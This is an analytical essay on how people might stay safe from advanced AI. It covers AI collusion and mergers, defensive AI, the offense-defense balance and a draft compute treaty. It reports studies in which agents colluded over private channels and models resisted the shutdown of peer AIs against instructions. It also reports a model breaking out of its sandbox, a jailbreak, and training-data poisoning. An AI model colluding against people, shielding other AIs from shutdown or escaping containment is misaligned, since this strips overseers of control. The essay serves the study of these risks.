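
Even a varied group of AIs might agree to divide the world among themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can prevent this, without trusting any one system, by giving different AIs different jobs. Some would propose plans and others would look for faults in them. People would choose among the plans, specialised systems would carry out the chosen ones, and further systems would check the results.

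Drexler argues that AI systems can collude more easily when they are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed despite a few defectors. Designers can create the opposite conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed tasks, restricting communication to a few channels, and giving each system one problem at a time with no memory of the last. They can also design the process so that one honest critic is enough to expose a deception. Drexler points out that developers have ordinary reasons to do most of this anyway, since competing proposals and independent checks improve the work.

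These measures work because each plotter doubts the others. In another invented example, five AIs could gain 20 each by seizing control together, but if one of them reports the plot, the others get nothing. People offer 15 to the first AI that reports it.

- An AI that is certain of the other four stays silent, because 20 is more than 15.
- If it thinks each of the others has a 10 per cent chance of reporting, the plot survives them with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Silence is then worth only about 13, so it reports.
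- If it also thinks there is only an 80 per cent chance that people will keep their promise, reporting is worth 12, and it stays silent again.

Copies of one model could be fairly sure of one another's choices, since they would probably all choose the same way. The reward also works only while people can provide it, so it runs into the commitment problem once AIs are much stronger than people.

Competition authorities use similar rewards against price-fixing. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) describe a cartel of European truck makers that the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros. MAN, a member, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose similar immunity for the first AI system to report a plot and hand over its records. They add that, unlike with human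 cartels, investigators may be unable to tell which system caused a joint outcome or whether the systems intended it, and a developer could escape a ban on one model by releasing a slightly changed version under a new name.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects Drexler's approach because it requires people to outwit systems much smarter than they are. He argues that if twenty superintelligences would all gain by cooperating, they will look for a way to do it, and may find one that nobody designed against. For example, each could predict whether the others would cooperate, and join in only if they probably would. In the example of the five AIs, accurate predictions could remove the doubt that makes an AI report. Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep weaker AIs from cooperating, but asks how those AIs would stop the stronger ones that arrived a few months later. Drexler would have the weaker AIs strengthen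 the world's defences before the stronger ones arrived.

AIs with different goals can still gain by cooperating against humans, so giving them different goals does not settle the matter in Drexler's favour. Suppose that two AIs each value control of the world at 100 and shutdown at 0. If they remove the people who could shut them down and then toss a coin for the world, each can expect 50. They have no reason to prefer shutdown unless each would lose as much from the other's victory as it would gain from its own. Developers have no reliable way to build AIs with such exactly opposed goals, and if they did build them, at least one would have terrible goals.

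The argument for preventing collusion is most convincing for the systems in Drexler's original text, which answer questions and have no power to act. People can keep such systems apart and restart them for each task. A coalition that has to stop a hostile AI cannot work this way. Its members must communicate quickly, remember past attacks, and watch what the others do, all of which Drexler lists as conditions that help collusion. Making a coalition better at protecting people therefore also makes it easier for its members to turn against those people, so separation cannot replace alignment in most of its members.

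### Deals that people cannot join

Misaligned AIs might ally against people even if they had nothing in common and disliked one another's goals. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay on AIs with broad, human-level abilities or better, argues that strong parties often ally against weak ones because they can negotiate with one another faster and more often than with the weak. In its hypothetical example, two rival colonial powers visit a tribe, and a member of the tribe secretly offers to help one against the other. But the rivals meet many times between their meetings with the tribe. They use the offer in their own bargaining, learn what each other knows, and settle their differences at the tribe's expense.

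Rivalry among powerful parties does not by itself give weaker ones an ally. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, European governments that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without any African ruler taking part. People negotiating with AIs would also have the disadvantage of being slower, since the AIs could exchange thousands of proposals in the time a person takes to read one.

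AIs might also be able to inspect each other and merge, which people cannot do. Mutual inspection could solve the commitment problem, because an AI could let another examine its code, run a copy of it through thousands of test situations, or check a mathematical proof that it will keep its commitments. People cannot open their minds to this kind of inspection, and they cannot dependably read an AI's mind.

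In a merger, the AIs would build a successor whose goals combined their own, then hand over everything they controlled. Suppose two AIs both want resources worth 100. The stronger would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources. War is therefore worth 48 to the stronger AI and 32 to the weaker one. A successor that gives their goals weights of 0.6 and 0.4 is worth about 60 to the stronger and 40 to the weaker, so both prefer it to war. Neither can break the bargain afterwards, because neither has any power left. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* is such a successor.

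The formula could in principle give people's values a weight too. But each party's weight depends on its bargaining strength, and people would have no way to check that the successor gave their values any weight. The essay points out that an AI could teach them how to check, but would gain nothing from adding another party to share with.

Both tools require AIs to solve the central problems of alignment, which people have not solved. To inspect another system, an AI has to work out that system's goals from its internal numbers. To merge, AIs have to build a successor with exactly the goals they agreed on. The essay predicts that superintelligences will solve these problems. Until they do, misaligned AIs would have as much reason to distrust one another as people have to distrust them.

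If AIs acquire these tools, an aligned AI could use them on people's behalf. It could show other aligned AIs that it was on their side, find hidden enemies among them, and make sure that a merged successor kept a share for humanity. A comment on the essay goes further and argues that AIs with some concern for people would naturally band together because they would share at least one aim, while misaligned AIs would form only temporary alliances. It compares the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

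The Allied victory in the Second World War shows that a coalition can defeat a common enemy and still leave a weak country to its strongest neighbour. Britain went to war over Poland's independence, but the Allies came to include the Soviet Union, which had joined in invading Poland in 1939 and changed sides only when Germany attacked it. After the victory, the Soviet Union dominated Poland for more than four decades.

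### Whether today's models favour one another

Experiments can show whether current AIs already favour other AIs, though not what superintelligences would do. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write their own versions. They then asked models to choose between two items that differed only in whether a human or a model had written the description, showing each pair in both orders. Human raters did the same task without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often each group chose the item with a description by GPT-4.

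| Item | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The difference was smaller for descriptions by the older GPT-3.5, and it disappeared for films. There were only 13 human raters, so the human figures are rough. The models are also several generations old.

The models may not have been favouring AIs as such. A letter by Yu (2025), *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, notes that the models weren't told who had written each text, so they may have liked a certain style. The models seem to share a preference for AI-written text, but when Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the original data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, he found no clear preference for their own writing over that of other models. The difference was about two percentage points, small enough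 to be chance, although the data would very probably have revealed a preference of five points.

A shared preference for AI writing could still harm people. If most buyers used AI assistants, a seller who wrote without AI would lose customers, and switching to another company's assistant would not help, since all five models had the same preference. Laurito and colleagues call this a "gate tax", because people would have to pay for AI writing to be considered at all. In a coalition that judged disputes between people and AIs, the same preference could decide many cases without any member intending it.

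*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models for collusion in teams that had to share out work, such as hospital transfers, software jobs or meeting times, for the benefit of the whole team. It gave two agents on a team a private channel and compared the results with those of teams that could only talk publicly. It measured whether the pair did better at the others' expense, and used another model to score the conversations for signs of collusion.

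| Instructions to the pair | Models whose pair gained an advantage | Models whose talk became clearly more collusive |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| None beyond the team's task | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues describe cases of "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often did not carry out the plan. Pairs without special instructions more often showed the reverse, gaining an advantage with little suspicious talk. A guard would need to check both conversations and results to catch both patterns.

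The result for uninstructed pairs is weak evidence of a tendency to collude. If the private channel had no effect, about half the models would still show some advantage by luck, and the chance of 11 or more out of 19 doing so would be about a third. A private channel also gives two agents more room to coordinate for good reasons, and one pair used it to avoid choosing the same task. The result for instructed pairs is much less likely to be luck, but it shows obedience to a bad instruction rather than solidarity among AIs. Most teams consisted of copies of one model, so the study provides little evidence about whether Drexler's mixture of different systems would help. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion, which supports another part of Drexler's case.

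*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports more direct signs of solidarity. All eight models it tested sometimes tried to protect another AI from shutdown, without being asked and against their instructions. This matters for a coalition because its members would have to shut down other AIs, including each other. Together, the experiments give no evidence that today's AIs are uniting against people, but they are a reason to test whether any AI meant to protect people will act against other AIs.

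### From alliance to empire

A coalition of AIs could protect people from outsiders and still come to rule them. This happened in the Delian League, an alliance that Greek cities formed in 478 BC after driving back a Persian invasion. Athens led the league because it had the largest fleet. Each member supplied ships or money, in amounts that Athens set. According to the historian Thucydides, many members disliked military service and preferred to pay. Their money enlarged the Athenian navy, while they lost the means to resist it.

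When the island of Naxos tried to leave the league in about 470, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. In 454 the Athenians moved the league's treasury from the island of Delos to Athens, and they kept collecting payments after the Persian threat had faded. The league had done what its members wanted, since Persia did not reconquer the Aegean, but it had no way to stop its own leader. The cities escaped Athenian rule only when Sparta defeated Athens in 404, and Sparta then put its own governors in many of them.

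Something similar could happen if the members of an AI coalition left most of the work to the most capable system and supplied it with chips, data and access to their networks. If one member had 40 per cent of the coalition's strength and its four partners had 15 per cent each, it would lose to all four together but could beat any two of them. It could therefore start to dominate well before it had half the total, if it kept its partners divided. Controlling something essential would also help it dominate. In the hospital tests by Nakamura and colleagues, colluding groups succeeded much more reliably when they included the agent in charge of supplies. The members would need to agree on limits to one another's share of computing power before any of them was strong enough to refuse.

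Even if no member came to dominate the coalition, a few companies would own the AI systems in it. This is safer than having a single owner in one respect. If one company ordered its AI to help it seize power, the other companies' systems could refuse and resist, much as America's coalition partners could have objected if it had tried to stay in Kuwait. But the companies might prefer to share power instead of fighting over it, and their AIs might not object. Betley and colleagues found that models' answers can reflect a preference for the company that developed them, which the models often don't disclose.

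Idowu and colleagues find that human cartels do well when a few parties deal with each other repeatedly, have much to gain, can keep out newcomers, watch one another closely, and face weak outside supervision. A protective coalition would meet the first four conditions by design, and if its members were the most capable systems, outside supervision would probably be weak too. Its owners could charge what they liked for protection or decide which governments received it, and people would have little say in either.

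New competitors can break up such an arrangement. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the French mobile telephone market, where three companies avoided offering cheap brands until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012 and forced them to. But a coalition against hostile AIs has to be careful about newcomers, because any of them might be hostile. If its members decided who could enter, though, they could cite safety to keep out anyone who threatened their profits.

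## Defensive AI under human control

A dominant AI or a coalition could turn on the people it protects. People could avoid that risk by defending themselves, using AI only as a tool to repair software, stop epidemics and guard power stations. If attacks nearly always failed, a stronger party would gain little from trying, and nobody would have to trust a protector. Switzerland stayed out of both world wars partly because its mountains and citizen army made it hard to invade.

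### Three proposals

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, argues that ordinary people should hold the defences. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies faster than those that help attackers. Examples include air filters, cheap virus tests, secure software, and prediction markets, which help people judge what is likely to happen. Anyone could copy many of the designs. AI would assist people instead of acting alone, and people might eventually connect to it through brain-computer interfaces. Buterin argues that when attacking is easy, people live in constant danger, and someone can pose as their protector and then stay in power permanently.

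Critics in AI safety reply that this work could take decades, while superintelligence may be only about six years away. Buterin finds this the most compelling objection. One response would be to make the owners of hacked equipment liable for the harm an AI does with it, which would give every hospital and power company a reason to improve its security. If that were not enough, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, though somebody would have to enforce the cut. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that the plan works only while inventors keep choosing defensive technology, and their incentives may change long after the plan's present supporters are dead.

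In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposes that a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies build AI to defend people against "rogue" AIs, which pursue harmful goals. He expects regulation to fail sometimes, because some governments, companies or criminals will ignore it. If the resulting rogue AIs were smarter than people, defenders would need AI that was smarter than people too. Governments would provide most of the funding, but the rules would forbid the laboratories from using AI to seek military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and coordinate the work.

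The laboratories would share their progress with one another, so if one lost control of an AI, the others would have systems of about the same strength to oppose it. They would keep much of their research secret from everyone else, because attackers could design around defences they had read about. This would make it hard for the public to check their work. The secrecy would also be hard to maintain. If five laboratories each had a 5 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 23 per cent, and one leak could expose the work of all five.

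Funding is another difficulty because Bengio wants the defensive AIs to be more capable than any rogue AI. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #74* reports that Anthropic alone has raised $65 billion. Publicly funded laboratories would have to match AI companies' spending or depend on their models.

Bengio's later proposal, a "Scientist AI", is meant to make a powerful defensive system safer to own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. One forms theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true or that an event will happen. The system would have no goals and take no actions. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The system could help scientists with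 research or serve as a guardrail for AI agents, estimating the harm each proposed action might do and blocking the action if the risk was too high.

LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio set up to develop this system, published a mathematical safety case in July 2026. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) explains that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and LawZero argues that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce this. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents people build on top of the predictor. These are large exclusions for a defence, because somebody or something has to act on the predictions. In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio says the next step after the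 guardrail is to design an agent on the same principles.

A guardrail for defensive AI must also account for the harm from doing nothing. Suppose an AI guarding a hospital proposes disconnecting the network to stop an intruder. The predictor estimates a 3 per cent chance of harming a patient if it does and a 10 per cent chance if it does not. A rule that blocked every action with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm would leave patients in greater danger. A guardrail also restrains only the agents whose owners install it, so people would need another way to stop a rogue AI without one.

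### Why equal skill need not mean safety

All three proposals depend on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that if attackers and defenders both get better AI, the two improvements may not cancel out.

Their model of cyberattacks counts zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have

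A × (N − D) / N

zero days. When both sides invest more, this number first rises and then falls. At first, each side finds only a few flaws, and they are mostly different ones. Once the defender has found nearly all of them, there is little left for the attacker to use.

In a hypothetical example, a system has 100 flaws, an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw independently with the same probability, and the defender immediately repairs whatever it finds.

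| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Unpatched flaws the attacker can expect to find | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

As both sides go from finding 10 per cent of flaws to finding 50 per cent, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws almost triples. Even at 99 per cent, the defender misses one flaw on average, and the attacker will very probably find it. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated tools to follow this pattern, helping attackers first and defenders later, if the tools come to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

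Defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. In the 90 per cent row, if the defender had already found 99 per cent of the flaws that the attacker found, the attacker could expect 0.9 usable flaws instead of 9, and its chance of having at least one would fall to about 60 per cent. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. Similarity between AI models, which weakens a coalition, could therefore improve software security.

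Another approach is to limit what an attacker can do with a single flaw. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites seL4, a small operating system core that gives each component access only to what it needs. Mathematical proofs show that the components stay isolated from one another, and vehicles running seL4 withstood a hacking test by the American defence research agency DARPA. If an attacker had to get through three independent layers, each as secure as the system in the 99 per cent row, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 63 to 25 per cent. Three layers as secure as the system in the 10 per cent row would barely reduce it.

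Some defences may never reach the point where more investment on both sides helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is probably one of them, because interceptors miss and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. If a defender fires one interceptor at each missile and four in five interceptors succeed, two of 10 missiles get through, and 200 of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is plausible but far from certain that defenders could eventually fill the air around a target with enough drones to stop a swarm. People who rely on physical defences against AI-controlled weapons could therefore become less safe as both sides expand their forces.

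History may offer some reassurance. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that forecasts of dramatic shifts in the balance between offense and defense are usually wrong, citing the lack of a long-run trend in death rates from conflict. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance, because they also depend on how often leaders choose to fight. Nuclear weapons made it much easier to destroy a city, yet none has killed anyone in war since 1945, largely because governments feared retaliation. The threat of retaliation might not deter an AI system that has no cities to lose.

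### Repairing software and protecting bodies

The 100-flaw illustration assumes instant repairs. If both sides find 99.99 per cent of the flaws, but the defender has repaired only 95 per cent of those it found by the time of an attack, the attacker's chance of finding a usable flaw rises from 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent. Once both sides are very good at finding flaws, the speed of repair matters most.

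Owners are often slow to fix their software, even when the fix is free. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack spread through computers whose owners had not installed the fix, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

AI can make writing fixes faster. DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which automated systems searched large programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. In the final, in August 2025, the seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. Today's models are much stronger, so these results probably understate what AI can now do. But the contest required only a working patch, whereas a hospital also has to check that the patch does not break its scanners and then install it on every machine.

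Biological defences take longer still. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. AI could shorten the design work, but trials, manufacturing and billions of injections would still take time. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, one case could become eight billion in about 100 days. People also cannot find and remove every weakness in the human body, so the pattern that eventually favours software defenders may not hold in biology. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later research.

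Buterin would rely on measures that work before a vaccine exists. In an imagined outbreak in 2042, people can update their pocket air testers to detect a new virus within a day of scientists identifying its sequence. Widespread air filtering has already slowed the spread. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when a tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months.

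These partial measures can add up. As an invented example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtering halves this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people follow the rules and each passes on only a third as many infections as before, the average falls to 1.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓) = 0.9. This is below one, so the outbreak shrinks. No single measure has to be perfect, which makes this much more forgiving than software security, where one missed flaw may be enough for an attack to succeed. An attacker could still design a disease that spreads by other routes, or one that the testers cannot detect.

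### Giving defenders a head start

AI developers have been trying to give defenders time to make repairs. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had already told the US government, and they are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which the government designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

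The companies say the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public. The defenders found them first, as far as anyone knows, and a replacement already existed. Even so, two of the world's most capable technology companies expect the switch to take months, and many hospitals and small governments will need longer. New cryptography also cannot protect messages that somebody copied before the switch and can decode later.

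A developer can also limit who uses its model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes narrower access in June, when the company, in collaboration with the US government, gave the earlier Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

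This arrangement fails if attackers can get past Fable's safeguards. A jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, led the US government to impose export controls earlier this year. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter blocks that technique more than 99 per cent of the time. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within 70 tries, so the company would also have to detect and stop repeated attempts.

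The Chinese company Moonshot had a harder problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it planned to let anyone download the model and could not supervise users afterwards. It therefore tried to make the model less useful for attacks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, finds Moonshot's account of these measurements unusually frank for a product launch. The reduction is modest, and others could train the model further to restore the lost skills.

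Barry found that the best open-weight models are about six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. That is roughly how long restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves about as long to replace their cryptography. Organisations that take a year to make comparable repairs would still be exposed when attackers caught up.

### Whether people can stay in control

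Attacks can already spread faster than people can approve a response. In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, initially doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. At that speed, one infected machine becomes about 16,000 in two minutes. Slammer did not use AI, and a fix had been available for six months. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* predicts that as attackers use AI to find flaws, defence will soon become too complex for people to manage unaided. More reviewers could check more decisions, but each decision would still take as long.

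People could instead approve rules in advance. They might let an AI block a suspicious connection for ten minutes without asking, but require it to get permission before shutting down a power station or breaking into a computer abroad. Advance approval works best for actions that people can easily reverse. However, a clever attacker would learn the rules and look for attacks that only a forbidden action could stop in time. Each such attack would pressure people to give the AI more freedom, and over the years the AI could come to make most of the important decisions without anyone having chosen this.

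A human with the final say may also have too little time to use it well. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. An official overseeing a much more capable AI would have even less reason to trust a hurried human judgement over the machine's.

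The tools may be dangerous, because a program that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and people can steal the program or the flaws it has found. WannaCry used leaked code that the US National Security Agency had developed for its own operations. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests requiring the agency to tell American companies about the flaws it already knows. This would help defenders, but the agency would lose some of its means of spying. Air filters and seL4 are safer investments because they are of little use in an attack, but they could not shut down a hostile AI that was already running.

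Defensive AI can also misbehave without being stolen. Testers usually run a model in a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model is better at finding bugs and less prone to breaking out of its sandbox. This is encouraging, but people who give such a model access to a power grid need it to stay within its limits every time.

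Adversaries might turn the defender's AI against it. The Center for AI Safety describes how they could publish text, images or code with hidden patterns that a developer might collect as training data, or break into the developer's computers and alter the model directly. Researchers have shown that the first method can work, and the center thinks developers have no reliable defence against either. It hopes that fear of such tampering will deter reckless uses of AI, in the same way as threats to sabotage a rival's project. The same fear could discourage a hospital from using AI that it needs for defence, while its attackers kept using AI against it. If thousands of hospitals relied on one model, a single hidden instruction could disable all their defences, so they would be safer using models from several suppliers.

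Even perfect defences would not stop people from slowly losing property and influence through lawful changes. Buterin's tools for judging information might help people notice these losses and organise against them, but people would still need enough political power to stop them.

### Who gets the best defences

Self-help's clear advantage over the other options is that people always have a reason to defend themselves. But most people can't build advanced defences, so they depend on suppliers. Anthropic decides who may use Mythos, and the US government showed with its export controls that it can limit access too. A supplier could favour its friends, charge high prices or cut off a critic. Exclusive access to the strongest systems could also help a small group stage a coup.

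Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. This gave officials time to prepare, but it also gave them knowledge that other governments lacked. If the US learned of a more serious weakness first, it could read other countries' messages until they changed their cryptography. Bengio worries that the Scientist AI could be abused in a similar way. He says in Goldman's *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026) that LawZero's board will have to help keep it from becoming "a tool of domination". The board includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The public did not elect the board's members and cannot remove them, though they may be good guardians.

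Restrictions also stop useful work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they had stopped too many harmless requests. It kept its bans on work such as virology and toxicology, which could help someone make a weapon but also a vaccine or an antidote.

Releasing the best tools to everyone would weaken the supplier's power but would also help attackers. Which effect matters more depends partly on how good the tools are, as the 100-flaw illustration can show. Suppose that at first only members of a restricted programme can use the best model, while attackers and everyone else use a weaker open model. Early on, the best model finds 60 per cent of flaws and the open one finds 20 per cent. Later, they find 99.9 and 90 per cent. The table gives the number of unpatched flaws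 that attackers can expect to find.

| | In members' systems | In everyone else's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Early stage, restricted | 8 | 16 |
| Early stage, released to all | 24 | 24 |
| Later stage, restricted | 0.09 | 9 |
| Later stage, released to all | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Early release makes everyone less safe. At a later stage, release does the members almost no harm and makes everyone else much safer, provided they can repair the flaws they find. If they repaired only 95 per cent of those flaws in time, attackers could still expect to find about five in their systems. For biological tools, where repairs are slowest, that stage might never come.

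Somebody therefore has to judge when a tool is safe to release. The developers and the US government now make most of these decisions. They are among the best protected while access stays restricted, so they have little to lose by waiting too long.

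## Treaties that limit AI, and who would enforce them

People who defend themselves against AI systems have to keep improving their defences for as long as those systems keep getting stronger. A treaty could remove that need by stopping anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Its enforcers would have an easier job than the other guarantors because they would police governments and companies, which have cities, bank accounts and leaders who fear punishment.

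The two-prize example shows how a limit could protect people. Humans had an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now but only a 10 per cent chance later. Suppose a treaty kept the later chance at 60 per cent. Fighting later would then be worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to humans, so the AI side would have to offer them at least that much to avoid a war. Humans could also get up to 1 in the first period, which would make peace worth as much as 1.4, the same as attacking now. The humans' later share would not need a guarantor as long as someone kept the limit in place.

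### A draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted the full text of such a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping all development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

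People who propose AI treaties would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore propose limiting the computation used in training, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance approval, monitoring, and only methods on an approved list |
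| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the upper limit. People could go on using those models but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further. A technical body could exempt projects it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical tools.

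The limits on training depend on controlling the chips. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent computing power, without monitoring. Such a set cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared sites that inspectors could visit. The owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Member states would track new chips from the factory onwards and normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join.

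Better algorithms could make a small training run as productive as a large one is now, so the treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would restrict the design of better AI chips too. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which might later admit other countries. Either of the two could veto the technical body's decisions. No one in a member state could begin a training run between the two limits until inspectors from both countries were present and had approved it in writing.

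If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, demand that the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. Member states could also restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These actions would have to be necessary and proportionate, stop once the danger had passed, and not serve as an excuse to take territory or change a government. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large clusters. It could still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence.

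### Where the chips are

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides inspectors' work under such a treaty into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips that have been hidden.

Inspectors have good tools for preventing misuse. They can watch a site with cameras, measure its electricity use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of its calculations to check whether the owner described them truthfully. If they are still unsure, they can cut the power.

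New chips are also fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten judge both jobs technically feasible today, though they don't consider legal and commercial obstacles or ordinary graphics cards.

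Hidden chips are the weak point in enforcing a treaty that limits AI. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Its search covered only large sites and used public sources, so governments could locate more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 secret data centres with 10,000 chips each.

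Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. The evidence for how small a centre they can detect comes from one study, in which a program recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all those that used less. Ten megawatts is enough to run about 10,000 H100 chips. The table compares how visible a cluster is with how quickly it could reach the treaty's upper limit.

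| H100s | Power | What an observer might see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 0.02 MW | Allowed without monitoring | 5 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers too large for the building | 3 days |

The times assume that an H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at full speed and 40 per cent of that in practice. Sixteen H100s would perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second (16 × 989 trillion × 0.4) and take about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and less precise arithmetic that runs twice as fast.

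On either calculation, a cheat with 16 chips would make slow progress, but one with 10,000 could finish before anyone agreed on a response, since the draft gives an accused government five days just to explain itself. A site with 1,000 chips would be harder to find than one with 10,000 and would still need only a month.

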